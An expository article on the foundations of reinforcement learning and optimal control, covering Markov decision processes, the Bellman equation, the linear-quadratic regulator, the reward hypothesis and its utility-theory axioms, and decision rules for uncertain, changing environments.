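# Limits of reward maximisation and optimal control as foundations for agents in changing environments

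## Reward maximisation and optimal control: the basic ideas and their assumptions

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions over time. Examples include a backgammon program, a thermostat and a robot that collects empty cans. Most theory of such systems rests on two related ideas. The first is that a rational agent maximises its expected total reward, where reward is a number it receives after each step. The second is that anyone with a model of how the world responds to actions can compute the best way to behave. Two fields have developed around these ideas. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Optimal control is the branch of engineering used to calculate, for example, the rocket thrust that takes a spacecraft to the Moon on the least fuel.

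Reward maximisation and optimal control have both achieved a great deal, but they share assumptions that often fail outside the laboratory, above all that the rules of the environment stay the same. Researchers disagree about how much of the two ideas still applies in a changing environment. Some critics would give up reward altogether, while many others keep it and give up only the idea of a fixed best way to behave.

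### Agents, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook of the field, counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its *environment*. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward, even when a chip inside the robot performs it. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could rewrite its reward would no longer have a task. An agent may know exactly how its environment works without controlling it, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

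The agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it receives the current *state*, a description of the situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

Sutton and Barto give an example that is small enough to work through in full. A mobile robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, return to its base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as letters, so the values for them in the table are simply convenient numbers.

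| Charge | Action | What happens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Stays high (probability 0.75) or drops to low (0.25) | 3 |
| High | Wait | Stays high | 1 |
| Low | Search | Stays low with 3 cans (0.5), or runs flat, at −3, and returns to high after the rescue (0.5) | 0 |
| Low | Wait | Stays low | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Returns to high | 0 |

The robot earns one unit of reward for each can, and its whole purpose is defined by cans and rescues. Sutton and Barto generalise this into the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They advise designers to reward what they want done, not how they think it should be done, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Whether every reasonable set of preferences can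 be expressed as a reward is a separate question, and the answer depends on axioms like those John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for rational choice in the 1940s.

An action may cost something now and pay later, so the agent's aim is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on. Some tasks break up into *episodes*: a game of backgammon ends, and the next one begins from the starting position whatever happened before. There a plain sum will do. The can-collecting robot has no last step, and a plain sum of its rewards grows without limit even if it does nothing but wait. The usual repair is *discounting*. The designer chooses a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and shrinks each reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay:

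G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

If γ is 0.8 and the robot collects three cans, then three more, then recharges, then collects another three, these four steps contribute 3 + 2.4 + 0 + 1.536 = 6.936 to the return. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 here, whereas without discounting the sum would be infinite.

Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that the discount keeps the return finite and favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read the discount as an assumption that the interaction will end at each step with probability 1 − γ. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. The discount is therefore part of the problem definition, and changing it may change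 which behaviour is best.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

In the robot's table, the current charge and the action are enough to predict what comes next, however the robot got there. The whole theory depends on this property, and a decision problem that has it is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, the expected reward r(s, a), and the discount γ. The probabilities are called the *dynamics* of the problem. The environment is *stationary* because none of these components changes over time, so the same action in the same state has the same chances today and next year.

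An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, whatever the starting state. Every finite MDP has at least one that involves no randomness. (One can also score an agent by its *regret*, the reward it missed compared with a stated alternative way of acting.) To find an optimal policy, write V(s) for the best expected return available from state s. The mathematician Richard Bellman built his method on a consistency condition that V has to meet. The best return from here combines the next reward with the best return from wherever one lands:

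V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. It supplies one equation for each state, as many equations as unknowns, and for a finite MDP with γ below 1 there is exactly one solution.

For the robot there are two. Write H and L for the values of a high and a low charge, and keep γ at 0.8:

H = max { 3 + 0.8(0.75H + 0.25L), 1 + 0.8H }

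L = max { 0.8(0.5H + 0.5L), 1 + 0.8L, 0.8H }

The entries in each pair of braces stand for searching, waiting and, on a low charge, recharging. Suppose the robot searches on a high charge and recharges on a low one. Then L = 0.8H, and the equation for a high charge becomes H = 3 + 0.6H + 0.16H, so H = 12.5 and L = 10. This policy is optimal because every other action has a lower value. On a high charge, waiting has a value of 1 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 11, which is less than 12.5. On a low charge, searching has a value of 0.8 × 11.25 = 9 and waiting has a value of 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, both less than 10.

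Recharging earns no immediate reward. It is the best action only because of the state it leads to, so the choice depends on how much weight the designer gives to future reward. With these numbers, if γ is below 4/11 (about 0.36), the robot does better to stay on a low battery and wait for cans.

Guessing is impractical with more than a handful of states. A standard method is *value iteration*, which starts from any values, puts them into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the results as new values, and repeats. Starting from zero, the pair (H, L) moves to (3, 1), then (5, 2.4), then (6.48, 4), and approaches (12.5, 10). The values must converge because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as Murphy explains. Here the error starts at 12.5, so 22 sweeps are enough to bring it below 0.1. The policy settles much sooner, with recharging coming out best on a low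 charge from the second sweep onwards.

### Learning when nobody knows the dynamics

All of this assumes that the table is known. Recht's (2018) survey, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, treats reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics and sorts its methods into three families. The first fits a model of the dynamics to past data and uses that model to plan. The second estimates the values of actions without modelling the dynamics. The third adjusts the policy directly, by trying variations and favouring those that bring more reward.

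*Q-learning* is the best-known way of estimating values. For each state and action, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. For the robot, the correct values, computed above, are 12.5 for searching and 11 for waiting when its charge is high, and 9 for searching, 9 for waiting and 10 for recharging when its charge is low. An agent that has these values needs no model to choose an action, because the best action is the one with the highest value. To learn them, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took a little way towards a target after each step. The target is the reward it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the state it has reached. Suppose the robot's estimate for recharging is 8. It recharges, receives a reward of 0 and now has a high charge, where its highest estimate is 12.5. The target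 is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves from 8 to 8.2.

The agent must also keep trying actions that look worse, or it will never find out that an early estimate was wrong. The simplest way to do this is to occasionally pick an action at random.

A table of estimates works for two states, but backgammon has about 10²⁰. For his program of the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro replaced the table with a neural network, which generalises from the positions in its training to similar new ones. The program eventually played better than the best human players. Recht cautions that such "model-free" methods avoid only a model of the dynamics. Someone still has to choose the form of the function fitted to the data, and that choice is also a modelling assumption.

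### Optimal control and the linear-quadratic regulator

Control theorists work on the same problem under other names. They call the agent a *controller* and the environment a *plant*, write x for the state and u for the action, and minimise a cost where reinforcement learners maximise a reward. The two goals are equivalent, since a cost is a negative reward. A more important difference is that their states and actions are usually continuous quantities such as positions, velocities and forces. A table can't list every state, so the unknown in the Bellman equation becomes a function of continuous variables. For most plants that function has no simple form, and approximating it on a grid becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows.

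The great exception is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, in which the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic:

next x = Ax + Bu, with cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step.

Here x and u may be lists of numbers and A, B, Q and R are matrices. As Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows by working backwards from the last step, a quadratic cost-to-go at one step implies a quadratic cost-to-go at the step before. A single matrix P therefore describes the whole function. Over an unlimited horizon the best action is always u = −Kx, where

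K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

and P is the stabilising solution of the *Riccati equation*

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

K is the *feedback gain*, which sets how much correction the controller applies for each unit of difference between the state and its target.

A plant with a single state variable shows the machinery at work. Let x be the distance of some quantity from where it ought to be, and let

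next x = 1.2x + bu, with cost x² + u² at each step.

Without control the deviation grows by a fifth at every step, from 10 to about 62 in ten steps. The designer takes b to be 1. If the total future cost from x is Px², Bellman's condition reads

Px² = min over u of { x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² }.

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + P(1.2x + u) = 0, and hence u = −1.2P/(1 + P) times x. Substituting this back leaves

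P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P), or P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0.

The roots are 1.952 and −0.512. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so P is 1.952 and the gain is 1.2 × 1.952/2.952, or 0.794 (0.7935 to four places). Under this controller the next x is 1.2 − 0.794 = 0.406 times the present one. A start at x = 10 goes like this:

| Step | State x | Action u | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −7.94 | 163.0 |
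| 1 | 4.06 | −3.23 | 26.9 |
| 2 | 1.65 | −1.31 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.53 | 0.7 |

The total over all steps is P × 10², about 195. A higher gain of 1.2 removes the deviation in a single step, but the extra effort raises the total to 244. With a lower gain of 0.5, the controller uses less effort but the deviation lasts longer, and the total is 245.

The constant gain is optimal for a task that never ends. If the task stops after a known number of steps, the best gain depends on how many steps are left. At the last step the gain is 0, because there is no future to improve. With one more step to go it is 0.6, with two it is 0.759, with three it is 0.788, and it approaches 0.794 as the number of remaining steps grows.

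Optimal control and reinforcement learning share mathematics as well as vocabulary. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Riccati equation is the linear-quadratic counterpart of the Bellman equation, and a controller that looks one step ahead, using a rough estimate of P for everything beyond, performs one step of Newton's method, a classic fast procedure for solving equations. On the plant above, a gain of 0.5 corresponds to a P of 2.451. One lookahead step gives a gain of 0.852 and a P of 1.964. A second gives a gain of 0.795 and a P of 1.952, which is the optimal P to three decimals.

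Recht defends this special case on the grounds that many systems are close to linear over the range in which people operate them (engineers work hard to make them so), and that the designer chooses the cost function anyway. Random disturbances that add to the state raise the cost by a constant but don't change the best gain. Recht and collaborators also proved that when A and B are unknown, one can observe the plant for T steps and design a controller whose cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction that shrinks roughly as √((d + p)/T), where d and p are the numbers of state and action variables, so four times the data halves the gap. However, the gain depends on the designer's values for A and B, and the controlled system in the example is unstable if the true b is far enough from 1.

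### When the agent cannot see the state

In both examples the agent is given its state, but choosing an adequate state is part of the work. For a mechanical system, the state must include velocity as well as position, because a vehicle moving towards an obstacle has a different future from one at the same spot moving away from it. If a motor's temperature limits its torque, the state must include temperature too. Lee's rule is to keep enlarging the state until any two histories that lead to the same state have the same possible futures.

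Often the agent has no sensor for the missing information, and the problem is then *partially observable*. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery gauge breaks just after a recharge. After one search, the chance that the charge is still high is 0.75. If the robot searches again without running flat, the chance becomes 0.5625/0.875, or about 0.64, by Bayes' rule. A probability distribution like this over the hidden states is a *belief state*. It sums up everything in the past that bears on the future, so in principle the agent can treat it as the state and the theory still applies. But a problem with two states has then become a problem with a continuum of them, and Murphy calls the general computation "wildly intractable". In practice designers give the agent its last few observations, or a neural network with some memory, though this may not be enough.

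Linear systems are again the easier case. If the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian, the Kalman filter gives the best estimate of the state, and the controller can apply the ordinary LQR gain to that estimate as if it were the true state. Lee proves that no controller with the same measurements does better on average.

### Where the ideas came from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had argued for maximising the expected value of a number, and optimal control added time to the problem. In the mid-1950s Bellman and others extended a nineteenth-century theory of Hamilton and Jacobi into *dynamic programming*, which solves for the value of every state. Bellman introduced the MDP in 1957. In the same decade Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in Moscow instead worked out conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy along its length. Rudolf Kalman put the linear-quadratic problem into its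 modern form around 1960.

Sutton and Barto trace the learning side of reinforcement learning to the psychology of trial and error, particularly Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", which holds that animals tend to repeat responses that were followed by satisfaction. For thirty years, research on trial-and-error learning and research on optimal control had little to do with each other. Sutton and Barto credit Chris Watkins, the inventor of Q-learning, with fully uniting them in 1989. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls thinking that reinforcement learning could be regarded as dynamic programming done bit by bit by an agent as it explores an MDP. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple, direct approach to the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems.

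### What the theory assumes

Sutton and Barto write that solving the Bellman equation directly relies on accurate knowledge of the dynamics, enough computing power and a state with the Markov property, and that these conditions rarely all hold. In backgammon the rules are known and the full state is visible on the board, yet they estimated in 2018 that the fastest computers would need thousands of years to solve the equation. Engineering problems quickly reach that size, since ten state variables, each measured at a hundred levels, give 10²⁰ combinations.

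Stationarity is a less explicit assumption. Recht starts with dynamics that may differ at every time step, then drops the time index to simplify the notation. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) restores this dependence on time and, in its most extreme case, extends it to the rewards, the observations and even the available actions. The paper also describes another view of change, in which the laws of the world are fixed but the agent doesn't observe some relevant part of the state. Such an agent can't distinguish a shift in the hidden part from a change in the rules.

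Written out in full, the assumptions are these:

- A single number, added up over time, can express the goal.
- The dynamics and the rewards follow the same rules at all times.
- The designer knows the dynamics, or the agent can learn enough about them from the data it is able to collect.
- The state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.
- Situations recur often enough to learn from, or somebody can reset the agent and let it try again.
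- A clear and fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment.
- Computation is free, in time, memory and energy.

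## Axioms: which preferences a reward signal can represent

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that a single number, added up over time, can express every goal. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. We can settle mathematically whether it is true, but only after defining what a goal is. So much of the field rests on this conjecture that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas.

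In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton (2021), went further. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to stay full has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The Go program AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences even though its only reward was +1 or −1 at the end of each game. Sutton's hypothesis concerns whether some reward can represent a given goal, while the newer one concerns the abilities an agent develops by pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world. Go is limited evidence for the newer hypothesis because its rules never change and a program can play it millions of times.

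The stronger claim soon drew critics. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses it as so vague that it is almost meaningless. This criticism has some force, because any behaviour maximises some reward if the reward can be chosen afterwards. Silver and colleagues grant the point and answer that they mean simple rewards which nobody designed to produce the abilities in question. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the idea to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested, calculating agent of economic theory, but the origins of a claim don't show that it is false. A forum post also titled *Reward Is Not Enough* raises a more specific problem. Suppose a bird gets more reward the better its song sounds, and also has to divide its time between practising and foraging. Practising then brings the least reward to the worst singer, who needs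 it most. Separate signals for the two decisions would solve the problem, but reward would no longer be a single number.

### Four axioms for choice under risk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a number can represent preferences over single choices. A *lottery*, in their sense, gives each possible outcome a probability, and a person's preferences rank all the lotteries. They asked for four things:

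- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this condition.
- *Transitivity.* Anyone who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate.
- *Independence.* Take a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another of the same weight that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Whoever prefers apples to bananas prefers the first coin, however small the chance of heads.
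- *Continuity.* If the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, there is some probability of getting the apple, and otherwise the chocolate, that is exactly as good as the banana for certain.

Continuity lets us assign numerical utilities to outcomes. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, a break-even probability of 0.7 gives the banana a utility of 0.7, and an even chance of apple or banana has a utility of 0.85. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of behaviour that it helps to produce.

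### The fifth axiom

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, extended this to agents that act over time. Their outcomes are *histories*, finite sequences of transitions, each an observation and the action that follows it. They count one policy as better than another if, from some step onwards, it always produces the better lottery over histories.

The four axioms are already enough to define a reward. If the agent's reward after each transition is the change in the utility of its history, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, each reward may then depend on everything that happened before. In a Markov decision process, rewards depend only on the latest transition, and Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom to obtain such a *Markov reward*.

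Write t·A for the lottery in which transition t comes first and A follows. The axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. One can state this without any utilities, as indifference (∼) between two mixtures:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

If γ(t) is 1, the weights are equal, as with a fair coin that decides between a good history A and a dull history B. A tedious transition t must come before one of the two, and the agent is indifferent to which one it delays. If γ(t) is 0.5, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and t itself brings a reward of 1. Then t·A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and t·B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The left side is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 and the right side is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10, and both equal about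 5.33.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the transition, for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The proof is short. The first four axioms supply u. Let r(t) be the utility of t alone, and in the fifth axiom replace A by h and B by the empty history. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves the equation. In the other direction, the equation makes u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equal to r(t) whatever A is, so the expression has the same value for B, and rearranging gives the axiom back. They have also written the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

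The equation has the form of the Bellman equation, but γ is determined by the agent's preferences rather than chosen by the designer, as it was for the can-collecting robot. It can also vary between transitions, and is 0 where an episode ends and 1 where delay does not reduce value. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar equation from a simpler condition, *memorylessness*, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A to B after any transition t. On its own, that condition also allows multipliers above 1, so a transition can magnify the value of what follows it.

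Under these definitions, the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the five axioms and fails for all others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this result settles the hypothesis as formulated, but seeks to go beyond it by arguing that open-ended evolution pursues goals of another kind.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

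*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour. A designer, Alice, sorts an agent's deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a Markov reward that makes every acceptable policy worth more than every unacceptable one. For some goals in some environments, no such reward exists. One example is the seemingly simple goal of always moving in the same direction, whichever it is, in a grid world.

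Two states are enough to see why. A machine alternates between state X and state Y whatever the agent does, starting in X, and in each state the agent presses a left or a right button. Alice wants it to take the same action in both. With γ at 0.8, the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + … = 2.78 for X and 0.8 + 0.51 + … = 2.22 for Y. The four policies have these values:

| Action in X | Action in Y | Acceptable? | Value |
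|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 2.78 r(X, left) + 2.22 r(Y, left) |
| Right | Right | Yes | 2.78 r(X, right) + 2.22 r(Y, right) |
| Left | Right | No | 2.78 r(X, left) + 2.22 r(Y, right) |
| Right | Left | No | 2.78 r(X, right) + 2.22 r(Y, left) |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. No choice of rewards can therefore make each acceptable policy worth more than each unacceptable one, since that would make the first sum larger. This holds for any discount and any pattern of visits that the agent's actions don't affect, because these change only the two multipliers. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, and the same addition shows that no reward can represent it.

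Goals that no reward can represent are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and constructs it if so.

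Whether a reward can express Alice's preferences depends largely on whether it must rank policies or only make the best one optimal. If she wanted only "left in both states", a reward of 1 for each press of the left button would make that policy the unique optimum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that this works for any single deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state. They also require the reward to rank the imperfect policies that training produces, because agents in complex environments seldom find the optimum. That is a good reason to care about rankings, but it makes inexpressibility a matter of degree, since a reward that misorders a few very bad policies may do no harm.

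The same-action goal violates the fifth axiom, under which a transition may shrink or close the gap between two continuations but may not reverse their order. Alice prefers left in Y if she chose left in X, and right in Y if she chose right in X.

Enlarging the state fixes this. If Y is split into "Y after left" and "Y after right", and the reward is 1 whenever the action in Y matches the remembered one, the two acceptable policies receive 0.8 + 0.51 + … = 2.22 and the other two receive nothing. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer, who may observe more than the agent, to keep such a memory and give the agent only the resulting reward. The memory here is a single bit, but a goal that depends in an arbitrary way on the last ten two-way choices needs 1,024 versions of every state. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on entire histories are a reasonable target for learning. Adding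 to the state can therefore often save the reward hypothesis, but it gives the agent more to learn.

Abel and colleagues also show that some goals have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. For such a goal, the designer has to know which environment the agent will meet. Skalse and Abate find the same dependence on the environment in goals about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known building, a designer can mark the rooms from which the agent can return and reward it for staying in them, but the marks may be wrong if someone locks a door along the way back.

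### Objections to the axioms, and replies

Completeness excludes incomparable values. A judge may be unable to rank a just sentence against a merciful one, which differs from being indifferent between them. If the judge were indifferent, a slight improvement to either sentence would make it the preferred one, and often it doesn't. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Because an agent has to do something, whoever writes down a reward still ranks the two options, but that reward then contains judgements its designer never made.

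Transitivity is easier to defend. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal contains a cycle of preferences. The traditional argument is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money.

Independence has been controversial since the economist Maurice Allais attacked it in the early 1950s. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, one of which decides the prize, in millions of dollars:

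| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because a certain million is hard to give up, and D over C, because 10 per cent and 11 per cent feel much the same. But A and B differ only in the first two columns, and in those columns A is identical to C and B is identical to D. By independence, anyone who chooses A over B must also choose C over D, so no utility function fits the popular pair of choices.

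The statistician Leonard Savage made the popular choices himself, but after looking at a table like this one, he decided that he had made a mistake and changed his mind. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put Savage's argument to students in 1974, many kept their original choices. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave differs from how they would express their goals. This explains choices made by mistake, but not those of someone who has studied the table and still wants A and D. Another defence is to redescribe the outcome, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than simply winning nothing. The choices then satisfy independence, but if any outcome can be redescribed according to the gamble it came from, no choice could ever violate the axiom.

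Many reinforcement learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. This seems irrational, because an agent that satisfies the independence axiom never strictly prefers tossing a coin between two options to taking the better one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness that comes from the environment, so the agent can value randomness in its own choices without violating the axiom.

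Ordinary risk aversion is compatible with independence. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. If utility is the square root of the total, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. These preferences satisfy the four original axioms but violate the fifth, because they depend on how much the agent has already collected. If it has already collected 100, the sure 5 brings its utility to √105 = 10.25 and the gamble averages 10.27, so the agent now prefers the gamble. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot. Both claims are correct, but they assume different definitions of the state. If the state includes the running total, the reward at each step can be the increase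 in the total's square root.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) build a general method on this device. They call the running total the *stock* and adjust it for discounting at every step. The method covers several kinds of risk aversion, as well as rewards that depend on bodily needs. They trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock. They also show that ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimise some objectives even when the state includes the stock, and that these objectives need an agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns.

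### Several objectives at once

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents should maximise reward but argue that the reward needs to be more than one number. An animal has to balance food, pain and reproduction, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. A single reward can represent a weighted sum of such objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that, among rankings based on the objectives' expected returns, a Markov reward can reproduce only those that some fixed set of weights also reproduces.

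This excludes some compromises. Suppose a taxi has three policies. One scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the extremes gets a weighted average of at least 5 and the compromise gets 4, so the compromise never wins. Tossing a coin between the extremes does better on average, with 5 on both counts, but every ride then scores 0 on one of them. An owner who minds this cares about each ride rather than the averages, and can score a ride by the lower of its two totals. The expected value of that score satisfies the first four axioms, and keeping both totals in the state lets it satisfy the fifth. The case against a single number is therefore weaker than it looks for goals that can be scored run by run.

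The objection to the independence axiom is stronger for constraints on averages. Suppose the taxi must maximise fares while keeping its average energy balance at zero or above. Option A brings fares of 2 with a balance of 0, and option B brings 5 with a balance of −1, so A is preferred because B breaks the constraint. Option C brings no fares and a balance of +1. An equal mixture of A and C brings fares of 1, while an equal mixture of B and C brings 2.5 with a balance of exactly 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the one containing B is now preferred. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constrained problems can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity.

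Continuity also rules out absolute priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any increase in its probability, so no break-even probability exists. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity the other three axioms still give utilities, but as lists of numbers compared in order, where each later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends this result to sequences of decisions. Defenders of continuity can point out that a taxi that gave safety absolute priority would never leave the garage, since every journey carries some risk. For a finite set of policies, a large enough crash penalty gives the same ranking as an absolute priority on safety. For example, if any two policies with different crash probabilities differ by at least one in a million in that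 probability, and their other returns differ by at most 100, any penalty above 100 million is enough.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping objectives separate helps an agent adapt to change. If fuel becomes expensive, an agent trained on one weighted sum needs a new reward and has to learn again. An agent that has kept separate estimates for time, comfort and fuel, and has learned good policies for various weights, can switch policies at once. A designer could instead include the fuel price in the state, but this helps only if the designer foresaw that the price would matter and the agent trained at different prices.

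The Markov reward has no obvious replacement. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including temporal logic, long-run average reward and rewards with a built-in memory. Several of them can each express a task that the others cannot, and none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

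### When nobody can list the possibilities

So far every lottery has had known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived the probabilities from preferences too. An *act* assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl either gives a six-egg omelette or ruins the other five. Breaking it into a saucer is safe but leaves a saucer to wash, and throwing it away may waste a good egg. The problem has two states, three acts and six consequences. If the cook's preferences among such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the cook chooses as if assigning definite probabilities to the states and maximising expected utility.

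Savage did not think anyone could treat life as a whole this way. Taken literally, "look before you leap" would require people to choose one plan for their entire lives with every contingency in view, and Savage considered such detailed planning absurd even for a picnic or a game of chess. He intended the theory for *small worlds*, in which the person can list the relevant states and consequences in advance. He had no general rule for picking a suitable small world and left the choice to judgement and experience.

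The list matters because Bayes' rule moves probability only between possibilities already on it. Suppose the can-collecting robot considers two explanations for a poor day, a worn battery and a quiet office, but the real cause is that somebody has moved its charging base. The robot will grow more confident of one explanation or the other, and no amount of evidence will lead it to the real cause. It can reserve 5 per cent for "something else", but nobody can say what each action would lead to in that case, so the expected utility cannot be fully calculated.

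Several decision rules require less. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that organisms *satisfice*, meaning that they set a level that is good enough and take the first option that reaches it. *Maximin*, which Abraham Wald brought into statistics, picks the option with the best worst case. *Robust satisficing*, a more recent rule associated with the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, also sets such a level, but picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in one's estimates and still reach it.

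These rules can disagree about a single choice. Suppose the robot's owner must pick one of four routes in the morning without knowing k, the number of ten offices that will be locked. Past records suggest an average of 0.3, and 50 cans would be enough.

| Route | Cans collected | Expected, if k averages 0.3 | Worst case (k = 10) | Reaches 50 cans up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 100 − 10k | 97 | 0 | k = 5 |
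| Offices and corridors | 80 − 4k | 78.8 | 40 | k = 7 |
| Corridors | 60 − 3k | 59.1 | 30 | k = 3 |
| Canteen | 45 | 45 | 45 | never |

An owner who maximises the expected number of cans picks the offices. Maximin favours the canteen, and robust satisficing favours offices and corridors. A satisficing owner who considers the corridors first stops there. This shortens the search but brings in fewer cans than offices and corridors together would, whatever the value of k.

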